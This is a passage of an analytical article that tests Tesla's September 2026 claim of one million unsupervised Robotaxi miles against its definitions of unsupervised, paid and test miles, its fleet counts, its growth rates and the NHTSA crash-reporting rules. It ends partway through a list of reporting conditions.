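# Tesla's claim of one million unsupervised Robotaxi miles, September 2026

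## Background: Tesla's Robotaxi service up to September 2026

Robotaxi is a ride-hailing service run by Tesla, the American electric carmaker. Customers order a ride in an app, and Tesla's software drives the car. The service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and by September 2026 it covered parts of seven metropolitan areas in Texas, Florida and California. Most of the cars are Model Y SUVs, which Tesla also sells to the public. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026.

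The level of human supervision varies by city and has changed over time. In the first months, a Tesla employee called a safety monitor rode in every Austin car and could stop it or take over. Tesla later began sending out some cars with only passengers inside, and it calls the miles these cars drive "unsupervised". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president for AI, announced a total of one million unsupervised miles at the Cybercab's launch in Austin on 3 September 2026.

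### Driver assistance and automated driving

Tesla also sells driving software called FSD (Supervised) to the owners of its cars. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving. The software steers, brakes and accelerates, but an attentive human has to sit at the wheel the whole time. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, has a footnote on the name: "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous." By Tesla's count, customers have driven billions of miles this way, none of them unsupervised.

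Engineers mark the difference with the J3016 scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and is named after the standard that defines it, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Up to Level 2, the features only support a human driver. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains this to the public as "You drive, you monitor". From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task. In SAE International's summary chart (2021), a Level 3 car can still request that the human drive; a Level 4 car doesn't need this help but works only under limited conditions, such as inside a mapped district, and a Level 5 car would drive under all conditions.

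FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system. A Robotaxi without a safety monitor must be at least Level 4, because nobody in the front seats could respond to a request to take over. According to 32cars.ru's *Tesla Model Y robotaxis go official*, Tesla certified its Texas cars as Level 4 under a new state law that leaves certification to the company. The level indicates only who does the driving, not how well the car drives.

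### Austin, with and without monitors

The service began on 22 June 2025. Reuters' *Tesla rolls out robotaxis in Texas test* (2025) described a small group of cars, with influencers posting videos of their first rides; it was the first time Tesla cars without a human driver had carried paying passengers. Dezeen reported that the first fleet had at least ten Model Ys. Riders needed an invitation, the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight in selected parts of the city, and the first rides cost $4.20. A monitor sat in the front passenger seat, according to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (2026). Dezeen added that Tesla might also be watching the rides remotely, though it was unclear to what extent.

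Seven months later, on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the first Austin rides with no safety monitor in the car. Elluswamy said that "a few" such cars were mixed in with the rest of the fleet and that their share would grow, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal (2026). Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* soon carried an update about new videos, in which black Teslas with monitors inside closely followed the cars without them. Electrek is openly impatient with Tesla's promises, but if it interpreted the videos correctly, Tesla had for the time being moved the monitors for these "unsupervised" rides into the cars behind.

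Musk had repeatedly promised unsupervised rides before the end of 2025, so this step came about three weeks late. Other forecasts missed by far more. In July 2025 Musk expected that half the US population might have access to the service by the end of the year, but it ran only in Austin and, with human drivers, around San Francisco. These misses are a good reason to discount Tesla's predictions, but a weaker reason to doubt a mileage total, which covers driving that has already happened and that Tesla can count.

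### The other six areas

Tesla next launched the service in Dallas and Houston, on 18 April 2026. It posted videos of Model Ys driving in both cities with nobody in the front seats. Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) noted that Tesla did not disclose the fleet size or prices. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes the rides in both cities as unsupervised from launch. GDN Online relayed that Reuters reporters who tried the service in the following weeks faced long waits and sometimes found no car available. One reporter took three rides in Dallas to a downtown address inside the advertised service area, and each time the car stopped about a 15-minute walk away.

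Outsiders could only guess at the number of Tesla Robotaxis until 28 May, when new Texas rules took effect under which operators register their automated vehicles with the state. The first official count was 42 cars for Tesla and 577 for its rival Waymo, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

Tesla expanded its Robotaxi service to Florida in July. It announced the Miami launch on 3 July, in a post reproduced by Pulse 2.0 (2026), and operated there without a safety monitor, according to the headline of TNW's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor*. Service in Orlando and Tampa began on 20 July, two days before Tesla reported its quarterly results. The service areas were small. Tampa's covered downtown and nearby districts such as Ybor City but excluded the airport and most of the suburbs, according to Tampa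 Bay Business & Wealth's *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Tampa* (2026). On the results call, Musk said that Tesla was adding cars and cities "as fast as humanly possible" while focusing on safety, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported.

In its July list for investors, Tesla gave all six Texas and Florida cities the status "Ramping Unsupervised", with Phoenix and Las Vegas still in preparation. At the beginning of September, some of the Model Ys still had safety monitors on board, according to the Reuters report in GDN Online. A trip in one of these cities can therefore be supervised or unsupervised, depending on the car, and the service's total mileage is larger than its unsupervised mileage.

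In the San Francisco Bay Area, unlike Tesla's other Robotaxi areas, a human driver still sits at the wheel. Tesla has carried passengers there since late July 2025, according to Refresh Miami. It lists the area under "Safety Driver" and says the cars run on FSD (Supervised) under a California TCP permit, which the state issues to charter and limousine businesses. Tesla has no California permit to operate driverless taxis or to test autonomous cars without a safety driver in the front seat. Its Bay Area Robotaxi service is a Level 2 service, and by Tesla's own labels none of its miles can be unsupervised.

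### Waymo and NHTSA

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. It began offering driverless rides around Phoenix in late 2018, about seven years before Tesla first removed the monitors from its cars. By September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 14 cities, according to Condon's Associated Press report *A Storm of Cybercabs* (2026). For Tesla, Condon cites a count of more than 200 unsupervised cars in six cities by the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* (2026).

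The two companies' cars also use different sensors. Tesla's rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances by laser. Waymo's long record is therefore weak evidence about how safe Tesla's system is, and Tesla needs its own record.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator for both. NHTSA says it sets performance standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and it investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short. It does not approve new cars before they go on the road. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars, and outsiders who want to check Tesla's safety record have to rely heavily on those reports.

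Condon lists three open federal investigations of Tesla that predate the Cybercab's launch. The first covers crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. The second covers dozens of cases in which Teslas using driver-assistance software ran red lights or strayed into oncoming lanes, some ending in crashes with injuries. In the third, investigators are examining why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly. This investigation matters most for judging the Robotaxi figures, because crashes Tesla has not yet reported are missing from the public record.

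### The launch of 3 September 2026

Tesla first showed the Cybercab as a concept on a Hollywood studio lot in October 2024. EVs & Beyond reports that the first production car left the Texas factory on 17 February 2026 and that volume production followed in April. It also reports that engineering tests on public roads began on 30 June and that employees started taking rides in July.

The Cybercab launch was quiet for a company known for its product shows. The guests were influencers and Tesla loyalists, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026), and The Verge's *The unusually muted Tesla Cybercab launch* noted the absence of journalists. Tesla did not stream the presentation but posted a 55-second video that evening, according to MediaPost's *Tesla Launches Cybercab In Lowkey, Unstreamed Event*. Musk did not attend, and the executives spoke for only about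 15 minutes. *Tesla Cybercab launch event full presentation recording in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that one of the guests, Kyle Conner of Out of Spec, filmed the whole presentation. Without his recording, the public would know about Elluswamy's announcement of the million miles mainly from the accounts of invited fans.

Tesla's customers in Austin could book a Cybercab in the Robotaxi app from the next day. Elluswamy had told the audience, "It's open to the entire public," but there were few cars and they served only limited areas of the city. On 2 September, the eve of the launch, the number of automated Teslas on the Texas register rose from 314 to 420 by the evening, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to the Reuters report in GDN Online. Waymo had 988 cars on the same register.

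Tesla had 420 cars registered in Texas, ten times as many as in late May, and a quarter of them had been added within a single day. RobotaxiTracker counted only about half that many unsupervised cars, even including those in Florida. Some of the other registered cars ran with monitors, and some had presumably not yet started work. Dividing a million miles by 420 therefore doesn't show how far a typical unsupervised car had driven.

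In a filing dated 3 September, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA immediately opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors met every applicable federal safety standard. The audit has no bearing on the mileage figure. Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*, explains that regulators investigate only certifications that they suspect of breaking the rules, and that Amazon's taxi company Zoox faced a similar probe three years earlier before it won approval. Tesla had answered the agency's 21 questions by early November, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version.

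## Establish what was announced and which miles it counts

### The announcement and its retellings

Elluswamy announced the million miles about three and a half minutes into a guest's video of the launch. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab to launch public rides in Austin Sept 4*, transcribed the sentence, which began with "As a testament to safety" and included "1 million miles of Unsupervised Robotaxi operations as of this moment". Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* and TechRadar printed a shorter version with the same number, but with "operation" in the singular and without the opening and closing words. The shorter version omits that Elluswamy offered the mileage as evidence of safety, which is a bolder claim than the distance alone.

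There is little doubt about the wording. Besides Kyle Conner, a second guest, Sawyer Merritt, filmed the presentation from the front row, according to Alvarez's *FULL VIDEO* (2026). Tesla's Robotaxi account on X later celebrated the same million miles. But the sentence doesn't list the cities, give a starting date or define "unsupervised".

People who repeated the news tended to fill these gaps themselves. Alvarez's launch article describes the miles as driven "without a human behind the wheel". This is a weaker condition than Tesla's, because it was already true of Austin in the summer of 2025, when the safety monitor sat in the passenger seat. *FULL VIDEO* gives the total as "one million unsupervised FSD miles in Austin", although Tesla's count covered six cities by July, and "FSD" could be confused with the supervised software in customers' cars. The Ukrainian site Auto24 went further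 in *Мільйон миль без водія* (2026), which says the cars drove on public roads with absolutely no human intervention and credits a faster pace of testing. Elluswamy's sentence mentions neither roads nor testing. James (2026) is more careful in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, using the phrase "without in-vehicle safety monitors", which leaves open what people outside the car were doing.

One widely shared post relabeled the total "rider miles", which would mean every mile had a passenger on board. Other accounts credited the miles to the Cybercab. But Model Ys had carried all of Tesla's Robotaxi customers up to the announcement, so any Cybercab miles in the total would have to come from test drives or employee rides.

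### The July figure of 380,000

Elluswamy gave the previous total, 380,000 unsupervised miles, on 22 July, during Tesla's call with investors about its second-quarter results. Tesla's cars had not yet driven that many by the end of the second quarter, though readers could easily conclude that they had from news reports that mention the call, such as *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026).

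In StatementDog's transcript, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Elluswamy cites more than 380,000 miles "now across six cities in two different states". The three Florida cities all opened after the quarter ended on 30 June, so the figure must run up to the day of the call or shortly before it.

Tesla's next quarterly report supports this. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), an article for the Chinese news service Tencent, puts the cumulative driverless distance at nearly 3.2 million kilometres at the end of September, an eightfold increase on the quarter before. That implies about 250,000 miles at the end of June, or slightly less if "eightfold" means that eight times the old total was added. Using 380,000 miles as the end-of-June figure therefore overstates Tesla's unsupervised driving in the first half of 2026 by about half.

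The miles were also less varied than the phrase "six cities" suggests. Orlando and Tampa had been open for two days and Miami for less than three weeks. Unless Tesla counted test drives from before these openings, nearly all of the 380,000 miles came from Texas, and a large share probably from Austin, where unsupervised rides had begun three months earlier than in Dallas and Houston. Elluswamy gave no breakdown by city in July. A million miles spread evenly over six cities would be better evidence that the software can handle unfamiliar streets than a million miles driven mostly in one.

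### Miles with a safety monitor

Tesla defines some of its other figures carefully. In footnotes to its second-quarter update, it explains that its number of active FSD subscriptions includes customers who paid upfront and excludes free trials, and that cumulative deliveries include unsupervised Robotaxis "placed into commercial operation". Both definitions come from Musk's 2025 pay award, so they affect his pay. The update has charts of paid Robotaxi miles and FSD (Supervised) miles, but none of unsupervised miles. Elluswamy gave the unsupervised total aloud on the call and didn't define it.

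The closest he came to defining the term was a short history of the service. He told investors that Tesla began with safety monitors in the passenger seats and had the first "fully unsupervised" Robotaxis in Austin "around the end of last year." The contrast implies that a mile is unsupervised when no monitor is in the car. Electrek also takes "unsupervised" to mean truly autonomous driving and explicitly excludes the Bay Area service. Electrek is usually critical of Tesla, so its acceptance of the term carries some weight, but it too is inferring the meaning from how Tesla talks.

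Tesla's older numbers provide a better check. In October 2025, Elluswamy said that cars without a driver had covered more than 250,000 miles in Austin, according to LongPort (2025). The driver's seat was empty in those cars, but monitors were still on board. If Tesla counted those miles as unsupervised, the total would have been above 250,000 in October 2025 and still only about 250,000 at the end of June 2026, even though the service had grown and opened in two more cities during those eight months. That is implausible, so the unsupervised count must exclude all or nearly all of the miles with monitors.

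That rules out the most damaging possibility, that Tesla reached a million by relabelling supervised rides. It also means Tesla has to sort its miles by trip, since cars with and without monitors were working in the same cities. Accounts differ on how common monitors still were in September. Electrek reported that basically all miles outside the Bay Area were unsupervised, while TechRadar found that ordinary Robotaxis often still carried monitors. Tesla has not published figures that would settle this.

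### Paid rides and empty trips

A paid mile is a mile a customer paid for, whether or not a monitor was in the car. Tesla charts the cumulative total every quarter but doesn't give the exact figure. Juurikas (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*, puts the total at roughly 2.4 million at the end of June. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) gives 2.5 million.

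Most of these miles were supervised. Even if customers had paid for all of the roughly 250,000 unsupervised miles driven by that date, those miles would make up only about a tenth of the total. The rest came from cars with monitors and from the Bay Area. The total must include the Bay Area, because the Texas fleet was too small to produce it alone. Electrek estimates that Tesla added about 900,000 paid miles in the second quarter. To drive that many on their own, the 42 Teslas on the Texas register in late May would each have had to carry paying customers for more than 200 miles a day.

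Electrek treats the unsupervised miles as part of the paid ones, reporting two and a half million paid miles, "380,000 of which were unsupervised". Tesla has not described them this way. The two figures are three weeks apart, and a car without a monitor also drives unpaid miles to its next customer, to a charger and back to its depot. Elluswamy didn't disclose whether his total includes those miles, but the phrase "Robotaxi operations" suggests that it does.

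Unpaid driving can account for many of the service's miles. The summary accompanying Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) puts the service at over a million miles in the Bay Area by October 2025, in addition to the quarter of a million in Austin. If Tesla added about 900,000 paid miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, the paid total at the end of 2025 was 600,000 or 700,000. On these figures, customers had paid for at most slightly more than half of the driving. Some of the rest may have been free rides or employees' trips from before the service charged for rides, so the proportion may not hold for 2026. Still, it would not be surprising if several hundred thousand of the million unsupervised miles had no customer on board.

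Whether a passenger was aboard matters less for judging safety than for estimating demand or how many people have ridden in the cars. An empty Model Y has to stop for the same pedestrians as a full one, and Waymo's rider-only miles also include trips without a passenger. Someone who reads Tesla's total as "rider miles" will misjudge both demand and ridership.

### Test drives and factory grounds

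TechRadar points out that Tesla did not say whether the million miles were all paid rides or also included testing. Tesla had done testing that it could have counted, including the Cybercab's road tests and employee rides, which began on the campus of the Texas factory. On 18 August CBT News reported that employees would also ride Cybercabs on Austin's public roads before any customers did. Tesla was also preparing more cities, and it lists testing as part of that preparation. It has not given the mileage for any of these activities.

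Tesla's wording suggests that the million miles exclude the Cybercab tests. Elluswamy spoke of "Robotaxi operations", and Tesla's second-quarter update describes the road tests and employee rides as "precursors to Cybercab deployment in our Robotaxi fleets". Since Tesla has not yet deployed the Cybercab in the Robotaxi fleet, the car's test miles should not be part of the fleet's total.

One small detail points the other way. Elluswamy dated the first fully unsupervised Robotaxis to around the end of 2025, but customers in Austin did not get rides without a monitor until 22 January 2026. He may have been rounding, or he may have been thinking of cars that drove around Austin without a monitor before they carried customers. In the second case, his idea of an unsupervised Robotaxi includes testing.

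A reader commenting under Electrek's article suspected that Tesla had got from 380,000 to a million by adding all of the Cybercab's driverless test miles, including those from before the July call. Tesla has not ruled this out, and Cybercab tests could explain part of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. To account for all 620,000 additional miles, each of the 45 Cybercabs on the Texas register would have had to drive more than 200 miles every day since road testing began on 30 June. Tesla may have had more test cars than it registered, but some of the tests will have had an engineer on board to watch the car, and those miles would be supervised.

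If the million miles include test miles, how much that matters depends on where Tesla drove them. Unsupervised test miles on public roads are real driverless miles, although Tesla can choose an easy route and a quiet hour for them, which it cannot do when a customer books a ride. Miles on the factory campus are much weaker evidence, because the car meets few strangers there and Tesla controls the site. There are probably few of these miles, since the employee rides only began in July and trips within one site are short.

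Three months later, on 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, again leaving unclear which miles it counted. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the total included supervised driving or road tests from before the paid rides. "Autonomous" is an even looser word than "unsupervised", so the December total may not cover the same kinds of miles as the September one.

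### Chase cars

In January, staffed Teslas called chase cars followed the first Robotaxis to run without monitors. In September, Electrek described this as a practice Tesla had since ended. Tesla has not disclosed how many rides had a chase car, when the practice ended, or whether the people in the chase cars could stop the Robotaxi.

An employee who follows in a chase car with a stop button is still supervising. One who can only watch and arrive quickly after a crash does little to protect the people in it. In either case, a person was nearby watching the car, so these miles should not be counted as unsupervised. Tesla very probably counts them anyway. Elluswamy dates the start of unsupervised driving to the turn of the year, and the chase cars were on the road in January.

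The early miles are a small part of the total. Elluswamy told investors that weekly unsupervised mileage had been growing at double-digit rates since the start of the year. At 10% a week, the cumulative total doubles about every seven weeks. Counting back from 380,000 in late July gives roughly 190,000 at the start of June and 95,000 in mid-April. Even if chase cars had followed every unsupervised Robotaxi until mid-April, they would have accompanied less than a tenth of the million miles. This estimate would be too low if Tesla later used chase cars in each new city, but Electrek doesn't mention this.

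### Remote driving

Electrek also reports that Tesla now allows "occasional remote control" of its Robotaxis. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates, so the car has a human driver during that time. This differs from remote assistance, in which a person answers a question from the software, such as whether it may go around a parked lorry, and the software then does the driving.

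Tesla hasn't disclosed how it counts a ride when an employee steers the car remotely for part of the way. Suppose a Robotaxi gets stuck at a building site halfway through a five-mile ride, and an employee steers it for a hundred yards until the software can carry on. Tesla could log five unsupervised miles, five miles minus the hundred yards, or none because a human had to step in. Elluswamy also gave no figure in July for how often employees drive the cars remotely.

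If remote driving is as occasional as Electrek suggests, the first two methods would give almost the same total. But people take over when the software cannot handle a situation, so they drive the hardest stretches of the trip. Software could drive 99.9% of a fleet's distance and the fleet could still depend on humans for most of the situations that would test the software. A crash during remote driving would also raise the question of whether to blame the software or the human. Electrek's article mentions remote control but also describes unsupervised cars as driving without a human "anywhere in the chain of command", which cannot be true while someone is driving the car remotely.

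Tesla's use of "unsupervised" rules out a monitor in the car, but it doesn't obviously rule out an employee in an office who watches the camera feed and can stop the car. Most people would call it supervision if each employee watched one car the whole time, but not if one employee looked after fifty cars and waited for them to signal for help. Elluswamy didn't mention the number of cars per employee on the July call, and without it "unsupervised" is better evidence of who was in the car than of how independent the software was.

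### Tesla's counts side by side

Besides the paid and the unsupervised miles, Tesla has a third large total, the miles customers have driven with FSD (Supervised). By October 2025 that total was over six billion, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). This is more than 6,000 times the one million miles that Elluswamy announced in September 2026.

| What Tesla counted | Total | Date | Scope | Source |
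|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles with FSD (Supervised) | over 6 billion | October 2025 | Customers' own cars, human driver at the wheel | Tesla North |
| Austin miles with an empty driver's seat | over 250,000 | October 2025 | Robotaxis with a safety monitor on board | LongPort |
| Paid Robotaxi miles | about 2.4 million | 30 June 2026 | All areas including the Bay Area, mostly supervised | Juurikas |
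| Unsupervised Robotaxi miles | over 380,000 | 22 July 2026 | Six cities in Texas and Florida | StatementDog |
| Unsupervised Robotaxi miles | 1 million | 3 September 2026 | No cities given | Alvarez |

The 250,000 Austin miles in the second row are easy to mistake for unsupervised miles. Webull's summary of the October 2025 call labels them "unsupervised", but Tesla didn't give its first rides without a monitor until three months later. The unsupervised count started from zero around the turn of the year and reached 380,000 in less than seven months. A reader who trusted Webull's label would conclude from the July figure that Tesla had added only 130,000 unsupervised miles in nine months, or about 3,300 a week. The 620,000 miles added in the following six weeks would then look implausibly large, and the obvious explanation would be that Tesla had quietly changed its definition.

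## Check the growth from 380,000 to one million

Tesla added 620,000 unsupervised miles in the 43 days from 22 July to 3 September, an average of about 14,400 a day or 101,000 a week. TechRadar gives a much higher rate, roughly 148,000 a week, but doesn't show how it calculated that figure.

### Weekly growth

Both rates can be right if weekly mileage kept rising. Suppose the total grew by the same percentage every week for six weeks. Going from 380,000 to a million means multiplying by 2.63, and the sixth root of 2.63 is about 1.175, so the total would grow about 17.5% a week. In the sixth week it would rise from 851,000 to a million, an increase of 149,000. Using all 43 days instead of six weeks lowers the weekly growth to 17.1% and the last week's increase to 146,000. TechRadar may have calculated its figure this way, in which case it is the pace at the beginning of September, not the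 average since July. It may instead have divided 620,000 by a little over four weeks, which would be a mistake.

When a total grows by a steady percentage each week, the weekly mileage grows at the same rate, so the 17% can be compared with the double-digit weekly growth that Elluswamy reported in July and, according to Compton, expected to continue "through the rest of this year". The million fits that claim, but so would a much lower total, because growth of 10% a week would have produced only about 680,000 miles by the launch.

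The weeks just before the July call are a better comparison. Tesla had about 250,000 unsupervised miles at the end of June and added about 130,000 in the next 22 days, or 41,000 a week, so the total was already growing by about 14% a week. Electrek compares the 620,000 miles added in six weeks with the "more than a year" that Tesla took to reach 380,000, which makes the increase look more abrupt than it was. Unsupervised driving had begun only around the turn of the year, and a total that compounds at these rates gains most of its miles in the last few weeks.

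### Enough cars?

Whether Tesla had enough cars to cover this distance depends on how many miles each car drives in a day. A reasonable assumption is 100 to 150, including empty trips. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet averaged 3.9 million rider-only miles a week in the second quarter. Divided among the roughly 4,000 cars Waymo had in September, that is about 140 miles per car per day, or somewhat more if the fleet was smaller in the spring.

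On this assumption, Tesla needed between 96 and 144 cars to average 14,400 miles a day. If the cars drove 149,000 miles in the last week, or 21,300 a day, it needed 142 to 213 by then. Texas had registered 314 automated Teslas before the additions on the eve of the launch, and that excludes the cars in Florida. Electrek notes that only a small fraction of the registered Model Ys are in operation at any given time, but the outside count of more than 200 unsupervised cars is close to the top of the 142 to 213 range, so the September figure passes this check.

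Tesla's claim is harder to reconcile with the number of cars counted in August. Steady growth implies about 15,000 miles a day around August 20, which would take 100 to 150 cars. A week earlier, the crowdsourced site Robotaxi Tracker had shown only 28 active unsupervised cars in all six areas, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Each of the 28 would have had to drive about 540 miles a day, averaging more than 22 miles an hour around the clock without stopping to charge. Either Tesla's mileage or the count had to be badly wrong.

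The car count was at least part of the problem. The site's creator, Ethan McKanna, found that some of his data had been lagging and revised his sources. He then identified 54 driverless cars in Austin and roughly 30 in Dallas and Houston. With 84 cars, the mileage comes to about 180 miles per car per day, and less if the uncounted Florida cars are included. That is above the assumed range, but a taxi can readily drive that far in a day.

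The revised count may still be too low. McKanna counted 54 cars in Austin from 170 rides logged over two weeks, about three rides per car. Those rides come mainly from people who use the tracker, and enthusiasts who ride in the same districts at the same hours will keep getting the same cars. A random sample of 170 rides across the whole fleet would have missed only a handful of cars, but Robotaxi Tracker warns that its trip statistics don't represent the entire fleet.

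McKanna also interned with Tesla's Robotaxi team over the summer, as The Next Web notes. This is a reason to want a second count, although the figure of 28, which would have embarrassed Tesla, came from the same site.

### Removed monitors, more cars or test miles

Electrek warns against reading the increase as growth of the whole service, because Tesla had been removing safety monitors from cars already in use. Once a monitor is gone, the car's miles count as unsupervised instead of supervised, but the service is no bigger.

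There is good evidence that this happened in Austin during these six weeks. Bonk (2026) reported the change on 20 August in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, though the headline included "might". All 170 rides in McKanna's sample ran without a monitor, and he found that cars he had previously marked as supervised were now giving unsupervised rides. Riders on Reddit and X described the same thing.

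The paid mileage gives a rough idea of how much this could contribute. Electrek puts it at about 900,000 miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), a vendor's blog post, shows the total rising from about 1.7 to 2.4 million in the second quarter, an increase of 700,000. By either figure, the service as a whole was not growing anywhere near 17% a week.

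If the Bay Area still did about four-fifths of the driving, as it had in October 2025, the higher figure leaves 180,000 paid miles a quarter for Texas. Doubling this to allow for empty trips gives 360,000, or about 28,000 a week. At that rate, removing every remaining monitor in Texas on 22 July would have added at most about 170,000 unsupervised miles by 3 September. The actual gain would have been smaller, because some of the Texas cars were already driving without monitors. These assumptions are crude, but even twice that many miles would leave almost half of the 620,000 unexplained.

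More cars are the most likely source of the rest. The Texas register listed only 42 Teslas in late May, but more than seven times as many even before the Cybercab launch. Electrek also concludes that the service had probably returned to growth, since 620,000 miles in six weeks is a lot for a service that had been adding 900,000 paid miles a quarter.

Some of the jump could still come from old Cybercab test miles, as the commenter under Electrek's article guessed. Tesla could add those miles only once, so if they made up much of the jump, growth should have dropped sharply after 3 September.

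### Nearly two million by the end of September

The growth rate did not drop after Tesla announced one million miles. According to 苏's account of Tesla's third-quarter report, the driverless total was nearly two million miles at the end of September. Tesla had added almost another million in 27 days, or about 256,000 a week, two and a half times the average of the preceding six weeks. The eightfold increase reported for the quarter is equivalent to 17% a week, the same rate as between the two announcements. An investor who asked a question on the October results call assumed about 15%.

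This is strong evidence that Tesla didn't make a one-off addition of old miles, but weaker evidence that it doesn't routinely include Cybercab test miles, because those would grow with the fleet. By October, though, the Cybercab also had a large commercial role. Musk said on the call that the Austin Cybercab fleet had grown tenfold in the month or so since its launch.

Most of the growth was in Austin. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla reported 438,000 miles there without a safety monitor, 30% more than the week before, according to Lambert. The highest weekly total for all cities was 558,000 miles. If both figures are for the same week, Austin accounted for nearly four-fifths of the miles.

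### Ten million by 2 December

Kothari noted that the ten million "autonomous" miles of 2 December might include supervised driving. Tesla published daily mileage alongside the total, so we can test this.

Tesla runs a mileage counter for the fleet and updated its speed with the announcement. 常岩CY (2026) reported in *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里*, on the Chinese portal Sina, that the new rate was 370,793 kilometres (about 230,400 miles) a day, up from 129,713 kilometres (80,600 miles) about six weeks earlier. The earlier rate comes to 564,000 miles a week, almost the same as the 558,000 driverless miles in Lambert's best week. If the counter also included the Bay Area cars with their human drivers, it should have been running noticeably faster.

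Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report provides a starting point for checking the totals in the same way. DoNews's *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, gives the distance up to 18 October as 4.99 million kilometres, or 3.1 million miles. This total cannot include the Bay Area's miles, although the brief lists California among the states covered. The unsupervised count alone should have reached about 3.1 million by then, and the Bay Area service had already driven over a million miles a year earlier.

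There are 45 days between 18 October and 2 December. If the daily mileage rose in a straight line from 80,600 to 230,400, Tesla drove 7.0 million miles in that time, bringing its total to 10.1 million. If it rose by a constant percentage, about 18% a week, Tesla drove 6.4 million miles, bringing its total to 9.5 million. The announced total lies between these two totals.

The figures would no longer fit if they included supervised miles. The total that Juurikas reported implies that customers alone had paid for at least two million of those by the end of June. With them included, Tesla would have passed ten million at least a week before it announced the milestone. Ten million is therefore plausible as an unsupervised total, though the estimate is too coarse to rule out that it includes a few hundred thousand miles of testing.

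| Date in 2026 | Total miles | Average per week since previous date | Weekly growth of the total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | about 250,000 | | | 苏 |
| 22 July | 380,000 | 41,000 | 14% | Compton |
| 3 September | 1 million | 101,000 | 17% | Electrek |
| 30 September | nearly 2 million | 256,000 | 19% | 苏 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 430,000 | 19% | DoNews |
| 2 December | 10 million | 1.07 million | 20% | Kothari |

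The 3 September total of one million miles fits smoothly into this series, and Elluswamy's forecast of continued double-digit growth had held as of the beginning of December. But all the totals come from Tesla, so they could still agree with each other if Tesla had wrongly counted some kind of mile from the beginning. The number of cars is the only outside check, and it is tighter in December than in September.

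At 100 to 150 miles per car, 230,400 miles a day would take between 1,500 and 2,300 cars. Robotaxi Tracker had counted just over 1,300, according to Kothari. That figure is probably close, since Texas had more than 1,000 Cybercabs registered by then, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). With 1,300 cars, each would have to drive about 177 miles a day. Over the service's 18 hours (6 a.m. to midnight), that is an average of ten miles an hour, including stops. A busy taxi can manage this, but if the 1,300 include Bay Area cars with human drivers, the driverless cars must have averaged more than 177 miles a day.

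## Check the safety claim against the crash reports

Elluswamy was presenting the mileage as a safety record well before the Cybercab launch. Smart Cities Dive quoted him as saying on the 22 July results call that Tesla had "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles and was "keeping an impeccable safety record". He added that any reports were of other vehicles "impacting us when we were stationary".

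He then told investors that "so-called experts" had always claimed safe driving requires lidar, radar and high-definition maps, and that Tesla was showing they were wrong. Compton quotes him as saying, "You can have safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras." Compton could not immediately reach Tesla for comment.

Tesla has not defined "notable". The claim was probably true in July if the word means a crash that injured someone, but it was false if the word covers every crash Tesla has to report to the regulator. The remark about stationary cars is more specific, and Tesla's crash reports are enough to check it.

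At the September launch, Elluswamy again offered the mileage as evidence of safety, but he doesn't seem to have repeated the phrase "zero notable incidents" from the July call. Neither Alvarez nor Electrek reports him saying it at the launch, and Electrek's article that day attributes it to the July call. Reports that Tesla claimed zero notable incidents in a million miles therefore combine two separate statements.

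### Which crashes Tesla has to report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. It obliges the manufacturers and operators it names to report certain crashes of automated cars and of cars with Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the order and its data, sets out two conditions for automated cars. The system must have been in use at some point within 30 seconds of the crash. The crash must also have had at least one of these consequences:

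- someone died or went to hospital
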